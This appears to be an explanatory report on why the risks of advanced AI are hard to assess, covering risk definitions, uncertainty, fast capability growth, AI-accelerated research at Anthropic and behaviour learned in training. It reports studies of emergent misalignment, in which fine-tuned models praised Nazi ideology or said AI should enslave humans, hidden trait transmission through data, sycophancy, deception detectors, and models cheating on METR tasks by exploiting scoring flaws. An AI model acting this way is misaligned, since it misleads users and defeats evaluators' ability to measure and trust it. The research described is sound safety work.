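# Why the risks of advanced AI are hard to assess: pace, learning, autonomy, breadth of use and human behaviour

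## What does an AI risk assessment estimate, and what can be uncertain in it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) risk assessment estimates the harm that an AI system could cause. Companies make these estimates to decide whether and how to release a new system, and governments use them to decide what to require of the companies. "Risk" means different things in economics, finance and engineering. Writers on AI often use the definition that two nuclear industry analysts, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), gave in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. The paper reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does?

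The answer is a list in which each line gives a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x* it would cause. The risk is the whole set of these triplets, R = {(s, p, x)}. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the formula "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare disaster and a frequent small loss the same value. A thousand thefts of $100,000 every year and a one-in-ten yearly chance of a $1 billion blackout both average $100 million a year, but a government would prepare for them differently. Kaplan and Garrick therefore preferred to draw risk as a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage.

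Take a question that developers and governments now face: will a new AI model raise the yearly damage from cyberattacks? Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the damage in each of their scenarios into four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

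Suppose 1,000 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $50,000 of damage. The total damage is $10 million a year. If a new model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the damage triples to $30 million. This effect is called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they had before.

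The models at issue are general-purpose AI, a term the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. One such model can draft a contract, answer a chemistry question and find an error in a program. An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a series of actions with little human supervision. A chatbot asked how to test a company's network describes the steps, while an agent can scan the network, pick a weak point from the results, try it, and try another if that fails. These systems have uneven abilities. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described systems that answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting the objects in an image, so an assessor cannot safely infer one skill from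 another.

### Hazard, capability and harm

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which also depends on safeguards. Crossing the ocean in a rowboat is a great risk, while crossing the same water on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* is a small one, because the liner provides better safeguards. They counted awareness as a safeguard too, since a hole in the road around the corner is less of a risk to a driver who knows about it.

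In the cyber example, the hazard is the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The harm is an emptied bank account or a hospital that cannot open its patient records. For the hazard to lead to harm, someone must want to attack, get access to the model and get past its refusals, the target must have a flaw the model can exploit, and the defenders must fail to notice in time.

Much of the published evidence on AI risk concerns the start of this chain. Developers run a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and publish the share it solved. Suppose a new model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark and its predecessor solved 40%. The gain is evidence about one factor in the formula, the probability of success, and perhaps about the number of attempts. To estimate yearly damage, an assessor also needs to know how many criminals will use this model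 rather than one they already have, how well their targets defend themselves and what a break-in costs. Defenders may use the same model to find and repair flaws first, so the damage could even fall. The risk also depends on whether the developer gives the model to fifty vetted security firms or puts it online for anybody to download, although its benchmark score is the same in both cases.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, and that its output has to be in units of likelihood and harm. Murray and colleagues used benchmark scores this way, as evidence from which experts and simulated experts estimated the four factors. In seven of nine scenarios, their models showed a higher risk with the AI systems of 2025 than without AI. They advise against using the exact numbers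 for decisions, which suggests that the method is still at an early stage.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Some uncertainty is chance variation, called aleatory uncertainty, which remains even when the odds are known. Aven (2010) distinguishes the chances that govern repeatable situations from our uncertainty about what those chances are. An AI model usually produces its output partly by random draw, so the same agent may break into a test server on Monday and fail on Tuesday. If its success rate is exactly 30%, 1,000 independent attempts will yield between about 270 and 330 successes about 95% of the time. A spread of that size hardly matters to a yearly total made up of many small losses, but it matters a great deal if one or two very large losses make up most of the total. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, and Touzet and colleagues point out that phishing attackers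 learn from their first hundred failures, so attempt 101 has different odds.

Nobody hands the assessor the figure of 30%, of course. Missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, is the kind that more evidence could reduce. Three successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%; three hundred in a thousand narrow the range to between 27% and 33%. (Even then the figure holds for the test server, and the difference between what tests before release suggest and what happens in use, the evaluation gap, may be large.)

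Risk assessors lack knowledge about the present as well as the future. According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), people in the United States and elsewhere who complained to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported losses of $20.877 billion for 2025, up 26% in a year. Fraud made up 85% of that, so the baseline is much smaller if only break-ins count as "cyberattacks". CyberScoop noted that an unknown number of victims never report. The Consumer Federation of America estimated the true American loss at $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

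AI's share of these losses is even less certain. The FBI's first separate count found 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million, PPC Land reported. The Consumer Federation's figure for AI-enabled fraud is $6.3 billion, about seven times as much. The ratio is the same for all losses together, so the Federation seems to have applied a single correction for under-reporting throughout. But victims who never learned that the voice on the telephone was synthetic would not mention AI in a complaint, and a general multiplier does not correct for that. If a new model added $5 billion of damage in a year, that would be about a quarter of the reported total for all losses but little more than 3% of the estimated one. Reported losses rose by roughly that amount in 2025 anyway.

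Risk is harder to assess when there are no similar events from which to take a probability. This is now called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) compared three cases. Anyone can work out the odds for a die from its shape. Fire insurers have a weaker basis for their odds, a count of past fires among buildings that are similar enough to group. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can also make an estimate, and may even feel 80% sure of it, but his situation is so nearly unique that no record of earlier cases can show how often such estimates turn out wrong.

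The cyber assessment involves a judgement like the factory decision, which is to estimate how many people who have never carried out a cyberattack will start because this model makes it easy. Earlier releases offer some guidance, but those models were weaker, prices were different and criminals had less practice. Beck (2025), in slides for a workshop on financial stability, went further and listed cyberattacks in general among the shocks for which "we do not have probabilities".

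Kaplan and Garrick would have rejected that conclusion. For them a probability measures someone's state of knowledge and is meant for cases where data are thin, so people who refuse to use it for lack of data have misunderstood it. Knight conceded that business people do put odds on unique events and have to. He also held that insurance and the factory differ only in degree. This leaves a narrower disagreement, over the 1981 paper's claim that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same risk. The claim is plausible for a turbine, where engineers can agree which other turbines are similar. It is much weaker for a new AI model, because experts dispute which cases are similar. One analyst may compare the release with that of the last model, and another with the arrival of ready-made hacking kits. Their estimates could differ tenfold even if neither made a calculation error.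 A number is still useful because it lets others see where they disagree, but it should not be given the same authority as a figure from an insurance table.

A list of scenarios can also omit some events altogether. *Black Swans and Financial Stability* (Barth and Schreft, 2025) reserves the term "black swan" for an event that nobody conceived of before it happened, so nobody can give an example in advance. Once one has happened, people can watch for others of its type. The nine scenarios of Murray and colleagues concern misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do damage, so they exclude an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers without being asked to. That event would not be a black swan, because people have already thought of it, and leaving it out is a choice of scope.

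To remedy this, Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a line called "other" and estimating its probability too. The evidence is that no such event has occurred so far, and the assessor can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to calculate the estimate. A longer record without such an event is stronger evidence that the rate is low. If unlisted events arrive at random at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−rT), which drops below 5% once *r* exceeds 3/*T*. A thousand reactor-years without one are therefore evidence against any rate above 0.003 per reactor-year. One month with a new AI model is evidence only against rates above 36 a year, which rules out almost nothing. The assessor can add the record of older models if they are similar enough, but judging that similarity raises Knight's problem again.

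### A reactor and a trained model

Nuclear engineers can start from a design in which they specified the pumps, valves and pipes. They know what each part is for and have records of how often parts of that type fail. If either of two pumps can cool the core, and each fails to start once in a hundred demands, both will fail together once in ten thousand demands, provided the failures are independent. To assess an event such as the unplanned shutdown of a turbine, Kaplan and Garrick combined engineers' knowledge of the design with the operating histories of the plant and of similar plants.

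The developer of an AI model does not write the rules that determine its behaviour. Training adjusts billions or even trillions of numerical values, step by step, until the model's output fits the data and the feedback well. The developer chooses the data and the training procedure, but cannot point to the part of the model that refuses to write malicious code and look up its failure rate. Touzet and colleagues describe such models as "grown". To find out whether the model will help someone break into a bank's network, the developer has to ask it in many different ways and count how often it helps.

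The comparison makes nuclear risk assessment look more certain than it is. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that the failure rates of components were uncertain inputs. Decades later, in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) still considered assessments of nuclear plants incomplete. He observed that only some analysts quantify their uncertainty, and he called for better treatment of human performance, external events and accidents involving several reactors at once. When a tsunami struck Fukushima in 2011, Unit 1 lost its means of removing heat because people had not fully understood how the safety logic of the valves would work under degraded conditions, even though a specification existed. Garrick also wanted to know more about sabotage and terrorism. This gap is a problem for the analogy because a cyberattack always involves an adversary who looks for whatever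 the designers overlooked.

The comparison also leaves out an advantage on the AI side. A developer can make exact copies of a model and attack them repeatedly at modest cost, which engineers cannot do with reactor meltdowns. An AI product also contains ordinary engineered parts around the model, such as access controls, filters and logs, which people can specify and inspect in the usual way.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

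Five features of advanced AI make the three questions hard to answer. The features overlap, and the table assigns each to the question it complicates most.

| Source of uncertainty | Question it disturbs most | In the cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| Pace: new models arrive before anyone has finished studying the old ones | How likely is it? | Last year's estimate of how often attacks succeed no longer holds |
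| Learning: training produces behaviour that nobody wrote down | What can happen, and how likely is it? | The model has a hacking skill that no tester looked for |
| Autonomy: agents take many steps without a person checking each one | What can happen, and how bad would it be? | An intrusion spreads through a network before anyone steps in |
| Breadth and context: one model serves in very many settings | What can happen, and how bad would it be? | A bank, a hospital and a power company all depend on the same flawed agent |
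| Human behaviour: people rely on AI systems or misuse them | How likely is it? | Criminals take up the model in large numbers, or keep to their old tools |

In the formula for yearly damage, human behaviour mainly affects the number of attackers, and learning mainly affects the probability of success. Autonomy affects the number of attempts, because one person can run many agents at once, and also the damage from each success. Breadth of use affects the damage too, because it changes how many organisations share a weakness. Pace can change all four factors between the day the assessor collects the evidence and the day somebody uses the result.

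## How does the pace of development make an assessment go out of date?

A risk assessment describes one model, set up in one way, at one date, but people rely on it later. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a risk report covering its models as of 15 July. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By then, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models that it had not released, so the report no longer covered its newest models.

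A model can also become more capable after its initial training. Bengio and colleagues observed that gains increasingly come from later refinement and from letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Laws that single out models by the computing power used to train them can miss these gains. The software around a model also affects its performance. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day on a benchmark of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context.

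A risk assessment also relies on assumptions about people and prices, which change. Criminals learn which requests work and running the AI model gets cheaper, so an old assessment can understate the risk. It can also overstate the risk, because defenders repair old flaws.

Assessors can work faster, but they then learn less about the model. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks before Anthropic released it on 22 September 2026. About two months later OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi compared with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

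### What six months can change

Suppose an assessment takes six months from the first test to the decision. A capability that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(6/*D*) in that time. The best-known measure of this growth is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. A seven-month doubling time gives 1.8-fold growth during the assessment. Later estimates of about four months give 2.8-fold growth, and METR's January 2026 estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024 gives slightly more than fourfold growth.

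If the best model at the first test had a horizon of four hours, the best model at the time of the decision would have one of about 7, 11 or 17 hours, depending on the growth rate. A year after the first test, the horizon would be about 13, 32 or 69 hours. The highest of these is about five times the lowest, so a delay makes the old result less accurate and harder to correct by extrapolation.

### How METR measures a time horizon

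*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and sets each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve to estimate the agent's chance of success on a task of any length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task is, and an agent usually finishes a "two-hour task" in much less than two hours.

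In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put the 50% horizon of that model at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. The two values imply a β of about 0.58. With that slope, doubling the horizon raises the success rate on a task of 4 hours 49 minutes from 50% to 60%, and it cannot multiply the success rate on any task by more than 1.5.

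A horizon 2.8 times as long would therefore multiply the success rate by at most 1.8, not 2.8. In the earlier cyber example, 1% of attempts succeeded and the yearly damage was $10 million. Six months of progress at this speed would raise the damage to no more than $18 million if the number of attempts and the loss per success stayed the same. This only illustrates how an assessor might use a time horizon in a risk model, because METR's tasks are not attacks on defended networks.

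*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's values up to February 2026. The last value in the table below comes from METR's November update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
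| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

These values depend on the set of tasks. With its first set, METR estimated GPT-5's value at 2 hours 17 minutes. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set and re-estimated the values for 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error.

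### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence about the limit of its ability. Lee found that METR's confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower, equal to about fifteen months of progress if horizons double every four months. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

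A month later METR gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The estimate is higher when those runs count as successes than when they count as failures. More test runs would not resolve the difference, because evaluators first have to decide what a cheated run shows about the model's ability. A model that finds a flaw in a scoring program has failed the task, but it may have shown a skill that matters for cybersecurity.

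METR released new tests on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented its evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old set. Faisal reports that the time horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

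### Test tasks and real work

Even a precise time horizon would leave out much of what an assessor wants to know. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. How much this matters depends on the harm. A hospital that lets an agent manage prescriptions needs it to be right nearly every time, but a criminal who can easily retry can make use of an agent that usually fails. At a 20% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success.

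Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human comparison group is small and biased. METR concedes part of this. Its contractors know less about each task than employees would know about their own work, so they take longer, which makes the horizon look longer. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

Data from inside AI companies give some idea of the difference. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the gap stayed the same, it would mainly mean a delay, which for OpenAI would be about twenty months if task length doubled every four months. But Naam contends that the gap is growing,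 because the length of task at which OpenAI's agents reach 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains evidence of rapid progress on longer tasks. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This is compatible with the finding that Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for its 50% time horizon while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, because models can get better at hard tasks without becoming much more dependable on easy ones. The Russian technology site iXBT mentions a further weakness in OpenAI's data in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which is that staff may have changed which tasks they handed over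 as the models improved.

### Other measures of progress

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. iXBT reports that OpenAI measured a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, using an internal version of the index. The periods and versions differ, so the two figures are weak evidence of an acceleration. Marcus pointed out in May that Mythos Preview, whose time horizon had alarmed many people, was close to the index's trend.

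Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a steady rise in the index is consistent with exponential growth in the horizon. By this rule, gains of 14 points a year imply a doubling every 4.3 months, and gains of 16.4 points a year imply a doubling every 3.7 months. On this evidence, public models in 2026 continued a fast trend without a sharp break.

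Individual benchmarks go out of date sooner. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, and six months later it was 62.7% with the standard software. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026, and Epoch declared the set saturated. Once scores approach 100%, a test cannot show whether the next model is slightly better or far better. The assessor then needs a harder test, which has no earlier results for comparison.

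### Forecasts and how they have fared

An assessor who knows that the evidence will be old by the time of the decision can try to forecast what will have changed, most simply by extending the trend. In METR's 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. If the horizon had then doubled every seven months, the average rate since 2019, it would have reached about 9 hours by the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If it had doubled every four months, it would have reached about 33 hours. METR's new result, about a working week, is close to the faster forecast. This is only a rough check because METR changed its tasks in between, but it suggests that people who relied on the average since 2019 underestimated progress.

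In the scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, software agents complete tasks several months long by late 2026. Naam estimates that this is more than 100 times too long for real research work, and the project has since revised its forecasts. However, Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the speed of AI research to be several months ahead of the same scenario. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but METR's estimate for Anthropic is now close to 2. An overall record of forecasters' accuracy is hard to compile because the same forecaster can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another.

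Longer-range forecasts vary more. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive, if it arrives before 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with outstanding records. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general one. Some of this spread comes from definitions, as the institute asked about a system better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

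The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates. According to Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, the OECD assigns them no probabilities, finds the evidence too weak to rule any of them out, and regards its projections as illustrations. Bengio and colleagues likewise consider it plausible that progress will slow for lack of data or energy, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. The scenarios are more useful for testing decisions than for forecasting. If a safeguard is adequate when progress stalls but fails when it continues at its present rate, the decision depends on the pace and needs an early review date.

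### Does AI speed up its own development?

AI systems already write code and monitor experiments for the people who build the next models. Better models may therefore shorten the time it takes to develop their successors, which may shorten it again. The extreme case, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, is called recursive self-improvement. Any estimate based on past growth rates would then be too low.

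Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought a higher value plausible. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

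METR reviewed the risk report as part of a wider assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It spent eleven weeks on the assessment, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the pace was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so without AI's help the pace would have been about 1.2.

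The factor depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses of the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR acknowledged that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and that tasks with easily checked answers may exaggerate the improvement. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Their explanation conflicts with METR's less than it seems to, because METR ruled out only training compute.

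Outsiders cannot settle this from the published evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. Even if they were right, they would not imply a twelvefold gain for the company, because people who work faster can still have to wait for experiments and decisions. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for resting too much of an earlier risk report on a small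 staff survey.

Direct tests of research ability have given more modest results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment with six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. With up to $10,000 per run, the two best AI models achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and two older ones made no gains that held up when checked. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. OpenAI's researchers told the company that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came mostly from people.

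The evidence supports some acceleration at Anthropic. A doubling of pace is plausible there for tasks with clear answers, but nobody has shown it for the industry or for research as a whole. The amount of acceleration affects how outdated an assessment becomes after six months. If the time horizon would otherwise double every four months, it would grow 2.8-fold in that time. Accelerating by a factor of 1.4 would make that 4.3-fold, and a factor of 2 would make it eightfold. The recent doubling time of 3.6 months may already include part of this effect. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

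## How much can tests show about a system that learned its behaviour?

Even on the day a model's training ends, an assessor would have to test it to find out how it behaves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Training adjusts a model to improve a score, called the objective. At first the score measures how well the model predicts the next piece of a text. Later it usually reflects how people rate the model's answers, or whether the answers pass an automatic check. The developer's goal, such as an assistant that gives true and useful answers, is harder to score. If raters can judge the tone of a medical answer but not whether the dose in it is right, training favours a confident tone even when the dose is wrong.

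A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each rating equals the answer's true quality plus a random error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves. If someone picks the highest-rated of many drafts, the share of the gain in rating that is a real gain in quality is, on average,

V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where V_q is the variance of quality and V_e the variance of the error. If the two are equal, only half the gain is real. Actual rating errors are often systematic, which is worse. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training will produce a model that agrees with its users when they are wrong, a fault that researchers call sycophancy.

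The objective also covers only the situations that occur in training. Suppose the person who asks for a bank account's details is its owner in every training conversation. A model that gives the details only to owners would get the same score as a model that gives them to anybody. The developer could discover the difference only by testing requests from people who don't own the account.

### Emergent misalignment

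A change in training can have effects that nobody would think to look for. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o additional training, or fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming tasks. Each sample answer was code with a security flaw, and neither the request nor the answer mentioned security. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

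The fine-tuned model also behaved differently on subjects unrelated to programming. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another AI model score the answers for harm. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AI should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50%. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

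In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned on secure code did not give malicious answers to innocent questions. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than its content. Models that had learned to comply with harmful requests did so, but they did not give malicious answers to innocent questions either.

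Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, with rates of up to 40%. A developer cannot rule it out by reading the training data either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that became misaligned after training on number sequences generated by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

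The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers with different AI judges and cut-off rules, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on odd but harmless material. Between 4.5% and 6% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned, so a rate of 5% may only show that unusual training disturbs a model. The rates of 20% and 50% are well above that baseline, although it comes from a different model.

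Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended on superficial features of the data. Forty examples of good financial advice seemed to cure a misaligned model so thoroughly that more bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

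Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made a broader comparison. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download, on each of thirteen datasets. They then used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

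A model that deceived in 20% of cases before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards would have a Δ of 0.5, because its rate rose halfway from 20% to the worst possible result, 100%. The average Δ over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Betley and colleagues found higher rates in more capable models, but in this comparison size made no clear difference and the two newest models changed least. This may not mean that newer models are safer, because the fine-tuning method may have altered too little of Qwen3.8-27B to affect it.

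Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict whether a model would do harm in practice. The finding still matters to assessors because companies often fine-tune models for narrow purposes, and nobody can yet predict which models and data will cause problems. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the original discovery was an accident, and compares the model's internal representations of different data to examine whether the spread to other subjects is as unexpected as it seemed. If such comparisons can predict the spread, developers could check a dataset before using it.

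### What interpretability can establish

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. If it were complete, a developer could inspect a model much as an engineer inspects a valve. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

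Researchers cannot simply label the units in a network one by one, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks the model's internal activity down into "features", only a few of which are active at a time. People can name many of these features. Researchers can also strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the model's output changes, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation. By mid-2024, they had applied the tool to models with billions of parameters.

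This work has helped explain emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues report that one team found a "toxic persona" feature that becomes stronger when a model learns to write insecure code and then activates on unrelated questions. Other teams substantially reduced the misalignment by suppressing similar patterns during fine-tuning.

Finding one feature that contributes to a behaviour does not show that no other part of the model can produce it. The tools are also unreliable. Barez and colleagues list several known faults of sparse autoencoders, including that the features can differ when researchers repeat the analysis from another random starting point. Gupta and colleagues cite work in which interpretability methods gave plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters. They also tested two detectors meant to recognise deception from a model's internal activity, and found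 that the detectors sometimes flagged honest text. They suspect that the detectors react to things that often accompany deception in the training examples, such as role-play or dramatic vocabulary. Rao and colleagues found that an internal signal that earlier research had linked to the onset of misalignment did not consistently accompany it.

Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the most important failures. On this evidence, interpretability in 2026 can help explain a behaviour that somebody has already noticed, and sometimes help reduce it. It cannot rule out dangerous behaviour that the tests missed. It is still useful as a second source of evidence, because its errors differ from those of behavioural tests.

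### Changes after release

Conversations with users do not change most models' parameters, but the system around the model can still change. For example, if a hospital uses an AI agent to arrange appointments and the agent keeps notes from one day to the next, a false note from Monday can lead to a wrong decision on Tuesday, even though the model is the same. If the hospital later connects the agent to its prescription system, an error that previously would have affected only the agent's text can lead to a wrong prescription.

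Earlier tests of the model remain informative in both cases, but somebody has to test the new combination. But if the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own records, the parameters change, so the earlier results describe a different model. The research on emergent misalignment gives reason to retest it on more than hospital matters. Developers can require such tests from customers who fine-tune a model through the developer's service. They have no such control over an open-weight model, and may never learn that somebody has altered it.

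### Tests that measure something else

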